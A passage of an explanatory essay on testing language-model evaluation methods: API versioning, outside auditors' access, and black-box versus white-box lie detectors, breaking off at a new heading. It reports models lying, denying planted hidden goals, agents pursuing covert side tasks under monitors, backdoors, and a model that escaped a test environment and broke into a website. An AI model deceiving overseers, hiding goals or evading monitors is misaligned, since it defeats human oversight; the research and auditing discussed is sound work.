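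The third exception is research on deployed products. Someone who wants to know how chatbots affect people should generally study the ones people use and explain that choice. Evidence of a harmful behaviour in such a product can matter immediately, even if it doesn't generalise.

Outside these exceptions, the advice to researchers is to use an open-weight model if they can, and otherwise to document how a closed one threatens their conclusions and what they did about it. Reviewers should require the methods section to cover stable versions and credit assignment, and should require authors to justify and limit any inference from a closed model. Michaelov and colleagues consider authors' failure to do so "valid grounds for rejection".

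They also describe an existing policy as guidance that reviewers should not ask for closed models as baselines. The policy, from ACL Rolling Review, the peer-review system for the main conferences in computational linguistics, is worded more softly: such a request "is only reasonable if it directly bears on the claim the authors are making". The guidelines give two reasons for caution, which are test contamination (a model may have seen the test questions in training) and the general lack of information about closed models. The guidelines also advise against claims that go beyond the sample. For example, language models of a certain size do not represent all language models.

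Under these rules, a reviewer can legitimately ask the team for a run on Claude, because the team offers its method as a lie detector for Claude and the comparison bears on that claim. The reviewer could not demand the run just because it would be interesting. The team could avoid the request by claiming only that the detector works on Llama 3.1-8B.

### Known answers

Open weights also make it easier to test a method. Researchers can plant any behaviour in an open model and check whether the method finds it, whereas a closed model's provider may refuse the training data. AuditBench, for example, is a collection of models with planted behaviours that researchers can use for this check.

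A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Let π be the share of answers that are lies, d the share of lies that the detector catches, and f the share of honest answers that it wrongly flags. Then

share flagged = πd + (1 − π)f.

If nobody knows which of Claude's answers are lies, the team can observe only the share of answers the detector flags. Suppose it flags 20 per cent. It may be catching every lie and flagging no honest answers in a set where one answer in five is a lie. It could also be catching 65 per cent of the lies and wrongly flagging 15 per cent of the honest answers in a set where one in ten is a lie. The team can separately measure the share of lies caught (d) and the share of honest answers wrongly flagged (f) if it tests the detector on known lies and known honest answers.

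*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) covers both situations. Its method detects whether a provider has changed the model behind an API. It sends the single letter "x", asks for one token and records the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, so the method repeats the request and averages the values for each token. It then compares the averages with those from an earlier set of requests and tests whether chance could explain the difference.

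To test this, they made 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned some for between 1 and 512 steps, deleted weights from others and added random noise to the rest. They then calculated the AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Log-probability tracking reached 0.915 and could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. A multiple-choice algebra test reached 0.878, and a comparison of sampled texts reached 0.670.

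Chauvin and colleagues applied the method to 189 live endpoints and found 37 suspected changes, but could not confirm any of them. They had written to four providers about earlier suspicions, but two did not answer and the other two declined to give details. The false-alarm rate therefore can't be calculated from the live data, and readers have to rely on the open-model results to judge how far to trust the 37 detections.

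A behaviour that a researcher plants through brief fine-tuning may be easier to find than one that emerges from a developer's full training. A good score on planted behaviours is evidence that a method can work, but the method may score lower on behaviours that emerge from full training.

### How much APIs change

The best-known evidence for the versioning problem is the 2023 comparison of ChatGPT versions by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, which produced the prime-number result. It compared releases that OpenAI had dated differently, so it shows that findings can stop holding when the release changes, not that a fixed version changed in secret. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that the comparison also measured how often a single version gave a different answer when asked the same question again. The rates were 2.8 and 7.0 per cent, far too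 low to explain the largest shifts between versions.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), a study of how chatbots respond to users who are sliding into delusions or conspiracy theories, found a more recent reversal. Tests of GPT-5 through the same API name, two months apart, gave opposite results on the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour. But the name was "gpt-5-chat-latest", which OpenAI can point at a newer model at any time. The earlier results also came from a different project, the automated benchmark SpiralBench, whose design Kirgis and colleagues adapted. The reversal is a good reason to avoid such names, but it is weaker evidence about versions that a provider promises to keep fixed.

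Chauvin and colleagues monitored far more models, querying 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes in a combined 6.9 years of observation, and xAI's 14 showed one in 2.8 years. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 were on open-weight models run by hosting companies.

The argument from stable versions applies much less to researchers who rent access to a model than to those who run the weights themselves. A published file of weights is fixed, but a hosting company can compress it, change the software around it or replace it. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) report in *Silent Updates* that Together AI served OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a compressed number format called MXFP4, while Groq served the same weights in a format it did not disclose. These monitoring data cast doubt on the statement by Michaelov and colleagues that hosting services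 resolve the versioning problem, which they make when suggesting cheap hosting to researchers without the necessary hardware.

OpenAI's clean record has limits too, because the method works only where an API returns log-probabilities, which excludes Claude, and Chauvin and colleagues set strict thresholds that ignore small shifts. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) note that infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers in 2025 and went undetected for weeks. At their peak, the bugs affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The same paper presents a detector that needs only text. It looks for prompts where the two most likely tokens have almost equal probability, so that a tiny change in the model can change which one it outputs. The detector requires a temperature near zero, which Anthropic's newest large models do not offer.

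Abraham and Bucknall examined what nine model providers disclose about versions. All nine give their models dated or otherwise versioned names, and five document names that customers can use to request a fixed version. None gives outsiders a way to verify that the model behind the API is the one the company evaluated. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in nineteen months. Anthropic comes closest to solving the problem, with fixed identifiers since the Claude 4.6 generation, but fixed versions can still be withdrawn, as Claude 3 Haiku was from the company's own API in April 2026. The terms of six of the nine providers also restrict benchmarking or competing uses in ways that could cover checking a model's version. A single rater did the scoring, although the co-author audited the evidence.

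Identical requests can also get different answers when nobody has changed anything. Servers process many customers' requests together on varying hardware, which causes small rounding differences that can change which token ranks highest. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), repeated requests at temperature zero produced distinct outputs in about 24 per cent of runs for GPT-4o-mini and 9 per cent for Llama 3.1-8B. But open models are not always more consistent. In five runs per question at temperature zero, *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* recorded an average of 2.3 different action sequences for Llama 3.1 70B and 1.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

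Random variation in a model's replies hardly changes average scores. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, compared temperature zero with the default temperature on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and the largest difference in scores was 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature, yet three runs for *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) all scored close to 96 per cent. Repeating the test can deal with the small variation in average accuracy. Random variation matters more for the lie detector, which has to judge one answer from small differences among a few replies.

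Outright substitution of one model for another seems to be mainly a problem with resellers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warned that a provider could save money by secretly serving a cheaper model, which would invalidate benchmarks run through third-party APIs. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested 24 endpoints of unofficial "shadow" APIs that claim to offer well-known models. Eleven failed a test that identifies a model from its answers. One reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" behaved like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model that scores 3.33 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems, while the real GPT-4o-mini scores 14.44 per cent. An evaluator can avoid unofficial sellers by buying from the developer. Partial substitution is harder to detect. As *API-TAIL* (2026) points out, a provider that diverts only some requests to a cheaper model leaves no visible sign in any single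 response.

### What a local test leaves out

Llama running on the team's own computer has no provider's system prompt, no filter and no second model to summarise its reasoning. Without these hidden components, the experiment is easier to interpret, but it is also less like using a closed system such as Claude, where they are part of what users get.

Kirgis and colleagues found that a model can behave differently through an API than in a chat interface. They started 14 conversations on delusional or conspiratorial themes and had another model play the user for 20 turns. They ran each conversation on GPT-4o and GPT-5, both in the ChatGPT interface and through API endpoints that OpenAI offers for evaluating the chat models. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat interface, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. The difference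 was smaller for GPT-5, which showed more harmful behaviour in the chat interface, so researchers could not correct API results by a fixed amount.

The sample is small, and the two human graders agreed only moderately on individual turns. Kirgis and colleagues also had to assume that both interfaces used the same underlying model, which nobody outside OpenAI can confirm. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a local test predicts behaviour in deployment, and a test on Llama changes the model as well as its surroundings.

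System prompts can also change without any change to the model, and a test of the weights alone would miss this. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which the Grok chatbot on X ran with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

Every "yes" in the open-weight column of Michaelov and colleagues' table is for a claim about the open-weight model itself. The table has no row for using one model to draw conclusions about another, which is what the lie-detection team wants to do. The team can repeat its experiment on a fixed copy of Llama, but Claude keeps changing, so evidence that the two behave alike may not hold for Claude's next release.

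With open weights, the team can test how the missing components affect the detector by adding a system prompt to Llama, then a filter, and recording how far the detector's accuracy falls each time. An ordinary customer of a closed model can't do this, because the provider controls which components are running. Anthropic publishes part of the system prompt for Claude's chat product, so the team could use some real text for the system prompt, but it would have to guess how the filters work.

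## The case for giving evaluators of closed models more access

Claude is a black box to the lie-detection team but not to Anthropic's staff, and Anthropic can give an outside evaluator any level of access in between. A third position in the dispute is that, because access varies, the right test for a method depends on who will use it, since a detector meant for Anthropic's staff has to be compared with different alternatives than one meant for a customer with an API key.

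Many people who take this position also want outside evaluators to have more access than they have now. Casper and colleagues argued for this in 2024, when every publicly known outside audit of a leading closed model had relied on black-box access and, at most, some documentation.

### What black-box audits miss

A language model can receive far more inputs than anyone can try, so an auditor has to guess which ones matter. If a model fails in one conversation out of 100,000, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 90 per cent chance of finding no failures, but a product with ten million conversations a day will have about a hundred failures daily. Some failures also occur only on unusual inputs that ordinary test sets leave out. A backdoor, for example, is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

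Black-box tests can also give misleading results. A developer who knows the questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the flaw behind the bad answers. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't help much, because its explanations often don't match how it reached the answer. And a developer who has only a list of bad answers can do little except train on those examples, which may leave the cause in place.

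White-box access lets an auditor look for the cause of a model's behavior. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot treats users who say they are conservative differently from users who say they are liberal. With text alone, the auditor can compare pairs of conversations and report that the answers looked the same, but with access to the model's activations, the auditor can also train a classifier on them to tell the two groups of users apart. If the classifier fails, the model probably has no basis for treating the groups differently, which is evidence about conversations the auditor didn't test.

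The example is less useful in practice than it sounds. A capable chatbot can usually repeat what the user said about their politics, so the information has to be somewhere in its activations. Finding it there doesn't show whether it affects other answers, so the auditor still has to compare replies or try steering the activations. Running black-box and white-box methods on the same model would better show how much internal access adds.

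Auditors would also benefit from access to the developer's code, internal evaluation results and training data. The developer may have spent weeks or months finding the right settings for fine-tuning a large model, so an auditor who has its code can start sooner. Internal evaluation results show which risks the company has already tested for, so the auditor can concentrate on the others. Training data can show where a behaviour came from. For example, the lie-detection team could check whether Anthropic had trained Claude on questions like the team's. If so, Claude's replies might reflect that training more than whether it had just lied.

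Google took the opposite view in 2021, when it lobbied the European Union on the draft AI Act. It claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. Even if Google was right about code, the claim doesn't cover activations or training data, and an auditor can learn more about a neural network from those than from its code.

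### Access without handing over the weights

A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and effectively give auditors white-box access through a special API. Auditors can also write their tests on a mock version of the model that they can fully access, then submit the finished tests to run on the real one. An open-weight model could serve as the mock. The team's work on Llama would then be useful even if Llama lies quite differently from Claude, because it would show that the test runs correctly.

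Auditors who need unrestricted access can work on the developer's premises. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Financial auditors likewise see confidential accounts, under non-disclosure clauses and legal rules on conflicts of interest.

Even if the weights stay on the server, a user may be able to reconstruct them from an API that returns the products of weights and activations, whereas a small subset of the weights would reveal little. The paper therefore proposes a procedure in which the developer can object to a particular request and get a ruling.

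### When passing a harder test is enough

Casper and colleagues also argue that a model's resistance to white-box attacks gives a stronger assurance than its resistance to black-box ones. Someone with the weights can do anything an API customer can do, and more, so if no white-box attack succeeds, no black-box attack on the same model will either.

The logic is sound, but an audit can only show that the attacks the auditors tried failed, and those may not include the ones customers will use. White-box searches tend to produce prompts that look like gibberish, while people write theirs in ordinary language, and hand-written prompts are among the most effective against language models. An auditor who runs only the white-box search may miss a weakness that an amateur could find in an afternoon. The inference is much safer if the auditor also runs the black-box attacks.

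Attacks on activations come closest to covering inputs that nobody thought of. Suppose no shift of size ε or less in one layer's activations makes the model fail. Then any rewording of the prompt that moves those activations by less than ε is also safe, because the later layers receive the same activations as they would from a shift that was covered. Rewordings that move the activations further are not covered, and auditors can't try every shift, so they rely on a search here too. The studies that Casper and colleagues cite as evidence that results carry over from activation attacks to unforeseen inputs used image models.

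The inference also requires that the auditors tested what the company deploys. Adding a filter that only blocks replies doesn't weaken the inference, since the filter can't make the model write anything dangerous it wouldn't have written anyway. Adding tools can weaken it, because a model that passed a test of what it writes may still do damage once a program executes its output as commands. OpenAI's advice on third-party evaluations calls the setup around a model the "harness" and notes that it can change how the system uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging a whole system or company by one part tested in isolation. Later training can also undo the result, since fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can remove most of a model's safeguards.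 If customers can fine-tune the model, the audit has to include fine-tuning.

A model that fails when an auditor edits its activations may never fail for a customer, because there may be no text input that has the same effect as the edit.

The inference applies to a model's resistance to attack but not to detectors. If a probe finds no sign of lying in Claude, follow-up questions might still reveal a lie, since the two methods use different evidence. So a team still needs to test a black-box detector even if a white-box one has found nothing.

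### The 2026 proposals

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that is. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels for evaluations of dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks. Each combines a kind of access to the model with an amount of information about it:

| Level | Access to the model | Information, with examples | When it might suit |
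|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal: the system prompt, a list of safeguards | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial: evaluation methods, filter thresholds | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive: full internal evaluation reports, controlled queries of the training data | A step-change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the result |

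They say that AL1 allows basic assurance, AL2 more targeted tests and AL3 probably the most accurate assessment of risk. The security conditions become stricter as access deepens, and include accounts that expire automatically, logs of what each evaluator opened, non-disclosure agreements and, for the most sensitive documents, reading rooms on the company's premises.

Evaluators also need enough time. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week they can run existing tests, but they usually can't design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. White-box access helps little if they have to spend the whole week writing code to use it.

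Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rate how much confidence an audit of a whole company deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out significant deception by it. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it for frontier AI generally. AAL-2, the near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's word. The two highest levels are not yet feasible. To protect sensitive material, the paper suggests showing some of it only to part of the audit team, on site, and using AI to summarise information too sensitive to share. Because systems change, an audit's conclusions should lapse when the conditions behind them no longer hold.

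These proposals largely agree with the 2024 paper, but their agreement is not independent confirmation. Stephen Casper is an author of all three papers, and staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would carry out such evaluations, co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*.

### What evaluators receive in late 2026

Until this autumn, outside evaluators usually tested a model shortly before its release, read a company's documents or made a short visit. METR, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, has done all three. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR also used evidence from an earlier review, including five passages missing from the public version of the report, a draft of an internal review, and replies to more than two dozen questions. METR also lists a three-week exercise in which one of its staff tested Anthropic's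 systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give evaluators more access. Anthropic said it would bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. By 15 October, six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted text. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the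 model's architecture. It is hard to write a new probe for a model without knowing how its layers are arranged, so employee-like access need not be white-box access.

METR's terms are the best of three planned tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in this tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report.

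*Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced OpenAI's programme with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that the team can consult code, training data and intermediate versions of models, but only for the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not because the information is unfavourable.

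The other agreements are narrower or serve a different purpose. thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the terms at length, reports that METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can sample from versions of the model saved during training. Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, with a longer assessment planned for 2027. Goodfire, which specialises in reading model internals, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's.

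OpenAI's new safety programme gives its four assessors less access than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's staff can speak freely only to people OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to others. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI links the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in September. The programme may well satisfy the accord, which asks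 for independent assessments but doesn't ask companies to give assessors the same access as employees.

Evaluators' access to information has grown faster than their access to models. Sampling from saved versions of a model, as METR will do at OpenAI, counts as black-box access in Charnock and colleagues' scheme, but the training records and monitoring data that come with it go far beyond what any API customer sees. A method for appointed evaluators may therefore have to work from text, though nobody else outside the company would have that text.

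### Objections to deeper access

Companies fear that an evaluator will steal or leak a model's weights, or have them stolen. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, which gave access only to public models, and had later probed its infrastructure. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Working on site avoids much of this risk, because an evaluator using the company's hardware has no copy of the weights to lose. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be the greater danger to trade secrets, because competitors regularly try to hire them. Tests on an outsider's own systems need separate precautions. In August, OpenAI described a case in which a contractor's misconfigured test environment let a model reach the internet, where it broke into a real website.

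Trade secrets are harder to protect, because the information that reveals how a company trains its models can also be what an evaluator needs to judge their risks. Someone who works with several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Redactions protect the company but prevent readers from checking the redacted evidence. Apollo may say how a redaction affects its conclusions, which at least tells readers where evidence is missing.

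Deeper access also takes staff time and can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest that standard terms would shorten negotiations and that a single liaison could handle requests. They also argue that the benefits may outweigh the costs, since companies already volunteer for outside assessments. This argument isn't very convincing, because those assessments involve only the limited access the companies chose to give.

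The most serious objection is that the company chooses its own evaluator. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, although the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticizes OpenAI for approving, in many cases, each member of the research teams. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but other outlets confirm the limits on access that the article describes. The nonprofit METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies supply the access and computing credit it needs, according to its *Featured Research*. Deeper access may even make this dependence worse, because an evaluator working inside a company has more to lose by displeasing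 it.

To limit conflicts of interest, Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. Black-box audits have the same conflicts whenever the company chooses the auditor, so the problem is not a reason to prefer them. It does give evaluators a reason to publish what access they had, since a weak audit that looks thorough can create unwarranted trust in the model.

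### Matching the test to the user

Someone who designs a method for closed models should therefore decide who will use it before choosing a model to test it on:

| User | Access to the closed model | Suitable test of a method |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, activations, gradients, training data and the deployed system | Run it on the closed model itself, against the best white-box method, and again with the deployed tools and filters in place |
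| Appointed evaluator | Whatever the agreement allows, often saved versions of the model and internal records | Rehearse on an open-weight or mock model, then run it on the closed model against the best method that the agreement permits, and publish the limits |
| Ordinary API customer | Text, and on some models log-probabilities or fine-tuning | Run it through the same API against other methods that the API supports, with open-weight models as a source of known answers |
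| Academic | A customer's access to closed models, full access to open-weight ones | For a claim about open-weight models, include white-box rivals. For a claim about a closed model, add a run through its API |

The lie-detection team has only an API key for Claude, so a reviewer can fairly ask it to train a probe on Llama but not on Claude. However, if the team recommends its detector to Anthropic, someone needs to compare the detector with a probe on Claude. Anthropic's staff could train that probe themselves, and they would have little reason to use the detector's follow-up questions if these did no better.

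## What internal access adds when both kinds of method run on the same model

A simple argument suggests that Anthropic's staff, with full access to Claude, can never do worse at detecting its lies than a team with only an API key. Anyone who has the weights can also send prompts and read replies, so they can run every black-box method as well. If B is the set of methods that use only text, and W is the set of methods that may also use the model's internals, then W contains B, and

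best score in W ≥ best score in B.

The best possible method with internal access is certain to do at least as well as the best possible black-box method, but nobody knows what those methods are. Experiments compare methods that particular people built in a limited time. A probe that uses only activations may well do worse than a judge model that reads the conversation, because neither method includes the other.

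The argument applies most directly to a method that starts from text and adds internal information. Suppose a detector takes the judge's score and adds w times the probe's score. When w is zero, the detector is the same as the judge, so some value of w does at least as well as the judge alone. But someone has to choose w using examples, and a value that works on those may make the detector worse than the judge on others.

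Even a weak probe can be worth adding to a judge. Suppose the judge misses 20 lies in 100 and the probe misses 30. The probe adds nothing if it misses every lie that the judge misses. But if their misses are independent, a team that acts on either warning misses only 6 lies in 100 (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06). Acting on either warning also produces more false alarms. If each detector wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest answers, again independently, the pair flags nearly 10 per cent. Separate scores for the judge and the probe don't show how much their errors overlap, so the more informative experiment is to add the probe to the judge and measure the change.

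Published comparisons differ on whether internal access helps. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026), a paper from the research organisation FAR.AI, calls the results mixed. It cites Parrack et al. (2025), where probes matched or beat black-box monitors on many tasks, and AuditBench, a collection of models with planted behaviours, where white-box tools failed to help.

### A lie-detection contest with two tracks

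A contest held in July 2026 came close to testing the inclusion argument directly. Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026) invited teams to build lie detectors with black-box and white-box access to models that the organisers had induced to lie. Nineteen teams submitted entries. In the black-box track, a detector could read each conversation, question the suspect model and consult a small judge model, Qwen 3.5 9B. In the white-box track, it could also use the suspect's activations and log-probabilities. The suspects were models from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 Super families, with 27 to 120 billion parameters.

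EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, led both tracks for most of the month and published an account of its methods. Its black-box detector uses the judge model in two stages. In the first stage, the judge answers the user's question without seeing the suspect's reply, then rewrites that reply as a list of factual claims, without hedging or filler. In the second stage, the judge classifies the reply as honest or deceptive twice, with the order of the two options reversed, to cancel any bias toward whichever comes first.

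The white-box detector keeps this procedure and adds two signals. For the first, EleutherAI shows the suspect model its own conversation as if for an outside audit, asks whether the final reply was accurate and honest, and compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The second comes from a linear probe, which EleutherAI uses only if the conversation includes tool use and the judge finds no claim it can check.

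The organisers provided two validation sets, Iris and Notus. These are the AUROC scores, averaged over the three model families:

| | Iris | Notus | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' judge baseline | 0.961 | 0.556 | 0.758 |
| EleutherAI, black-box | 0.966 | 0.885 | 0.926 |
| EleutherAI, white-box | 0.987 | 0.903 | 0.945 |

One way to express the value of internal access is to ask how much of the total improvement over the baseline text alone achieves:

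(0.926 − 0.758) / (0.945 − 0.758) = 0.168 / 0.187 ≈ 0.90.

On this measure, text alone recovered about 90 per cent of the gain across Notus and Iris combined. It recovered 95 per cent on Notus, where the baseline was close to guessing, but only 20 per cent on Iris, which the baseline had nearly solved, leaving little to gain. Internal access cut the remaining gap to a perfect score from 0.034 to 0.013 on Iris, but only from 0.115 to 0.097 on Notus.

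The choice of metric also matters. For the first three weeks, the contest ranked entries by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. The baseline scored 0.681, EleutherAI's black-box detector 0.832 and its white-box detector 0.890, so the black-box detector achieved 72 per cent of the white-box detector's gain over the baseline. Unlike AUROC, balanced accuracy depends on the threshold a detector uses to separate honest from deceptive answers.

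The white-box detector scored higher than the black-box detector in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Nemotron on Notus, where the white-box detector scored 0.905 and the black-box detector 0.923. The white-box detector includes everything in the black-box detector, but the signals it adds lowered the score on that dataset.

These results come from one competitor, EleutherAI. A rival's black-box entry beat every white-box entry in the first week, which persuaded EleutherAI to put most of its effort into black-box methods. It learned only later that the rival had used a stronger judge than the rules allowed. A team that had spent the month on activations might have found a larger gap.

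SAIN Groningen, which overtook EleutherAI on the last day, reached roughly 0.97 in the white-box track and 0.95 in the black-box track. The gap was about the same even though the team used a different method. The final ranking depends on hidden test data, and EleutherAI wrote its account before the organisers announced those results. Teams could submit a new version every 30 minutes during the main phase, so the validation scores in both tracks are probably too high.

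EleutherAI's "white-box" detector uses more than activations. It also compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which takes only log-probabilities. Some closed APIs return these, so that part of the detector needs only grey-box access. EleutherAI used this comparison on every example but the probe on only some, so activations may account for little of the 0.019 difference between its two detectors.

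The contest results were less encouraging for follow-up questions. One of the organisers' black-box baselines, called the "unrelated questions probe", appears from its name to work much like the lie-detection team's method. It averaged 0.567, not far above guessing, although it reached 0.786 for Gemma on Iris.

### Why a judge model can catch lies from text

Most of the lies in the contest's development data were false statements about the world, such as that Fiji is a brand of bottled water. A judge model can catch these by checking facts. It needs no access to the suspect model's beliefs, because the two models learned mostly the same facts from similar text.

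EleutherAI tested this with 120 trivia questions. Gemma 3 27B had answered 60 of them correctly in all five trials and the other 60 wrong every time. EleutherAI then paired every question with the same apology for not knowing the answer, so the wording gave no clue to whether the reply was a lie. The reply was a lie for the first 60 questions and true for the rest. Three judge models still scored between 0.66 and 0.76 at telling the two apart. Whether the judge could answer the question itself was a better predictor, at about 0.82. The judge and the suspect model largely lacked the same knowledge. When one did not know an answer, the other failed about 96 per cent of the time, compared with about 23 per cent over all the questions.

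The judge succeeded in this experiment by guessing what Gemma was likely to know. That is useful for detecting lies, but only if the lie concerns something the judge also knows. When a model denied something about itself, with no outside fact to check, the judges did no better than chance.

Probes can also be unreliable across different kinds of deception. After the contest, EleutherAI ran five linear probes on 28 sets of conversations with various kinds of deception. Each probe did very well on some sets but scored significantly below 0.5 on at least one, meaning it tended to rate lies as more honest than honest answers. A direction in the activations that marks lying in one setting can apparently mean something else in another, so EleutherAI restricted its own probe to a narrow set of cases.

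### Identical denials from two models

Hollinsworth and colleagues deal with both problems. They distinguish two kinds of statement that a model makes while believing the opposite. A contextual falsehood contradicts something earlier in the conversation, so anyone who reads the whole conversation can detect it. For example, a program reports a failed test and the model then claims that the test passed. Only someone who knows more about the model than the conversation shows can detect an introspective falsehood, such as the model's denial that it has a hidden goal.

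Their training data consists almost entirely of contextual falsehoods and lies about well-known facts, because the labels for these don't depend on which model is being tested. The dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 conversations from 28 families, such as deception games and chats in which the assistant misreports what a tool returned. Many end with a follow-up question like "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply that is either true or false. The probes range from simple linear probes to a small transformer that combines activations from six layers and all the tokens of the last exchange.

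To use a probe on a new conversation, the experimenters add a follow-up question and prefill the answer, once with "Yes." and once with "No.". The score is the difference between the probe's two outputs, which cancels the effect of anything in the conversation that shifts both equally. The lie-detection team's method also begins with a follow-up question. The main difference is that its classifier receives the model's reply, while the probe receives the activations behind it.

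They then tested the probes on AI agents that carried out computing tasks. In some runs the agent also had instructions to complete a hidden side task that the user had not asked for. A judge model labelled each step, and the detectors had to separate the steps after the side task began from all the others. These are the best AUROC scores in two test environments:

| | SHADE-Arena | BashArena |
|---|---|---|
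| Best probe | 0.987 | 0.980 |
| Best text monitor without access to the agent's reasoning | 0.977 | 0.976 |

The differences in performance between the probes and the text monitors are small, but the probes cost less to run. The text monitors are large language models that read the whole record of the agent's work at each step, and Hollinsworth and colleagues say they cost orders of magnitude more. The comparison leaves out the strongest kind of text monitor, which also reads the agent's chain of thought. The API monitors, including Claude Opus 5.5, are also missing from the SHADE-Arena comparison on the largest Qwen model because they blocked too many requests.

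The follow-up question also gives the probe a hint. On BashArena, the question is whether the agent worked towards a hidden side task, because less specific questions caused false alarms in long runs. Someone who didn't know what kind of misbehaviour to expect might get a worse result.

The experiment on hidden goals shows a larger gap between the two kinds of access. Hollinsworth and colleagues took two models, one with a particular planted goal and one without it, and had both deny the goal in the same words. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so a detector that reads only the transcript cannot tell the lie from the honest denial and can score no better than chance (0.5). The probe scored 0.995. At a threshold set on its training data, it caught 94 per cent of the lies and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the honest denials. Cooney et al. (2026) had earlier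 found probes ineffective in this setting, so the result seems to depend on the larger dataset or more complex probes that Hollinsworth and colleagues used.

Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that nobody can detect such lies from a model's visible outputs alone. That is true of someone who has only the denial, but an auditor with black-box access can keep talking to the model, and a model with a hidden goal should behave differently from one without it in at least some other conversations. Two collections of models with planted secrets provide evidence on how often auditors find that difference.

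### Audits of models with planted behaviours

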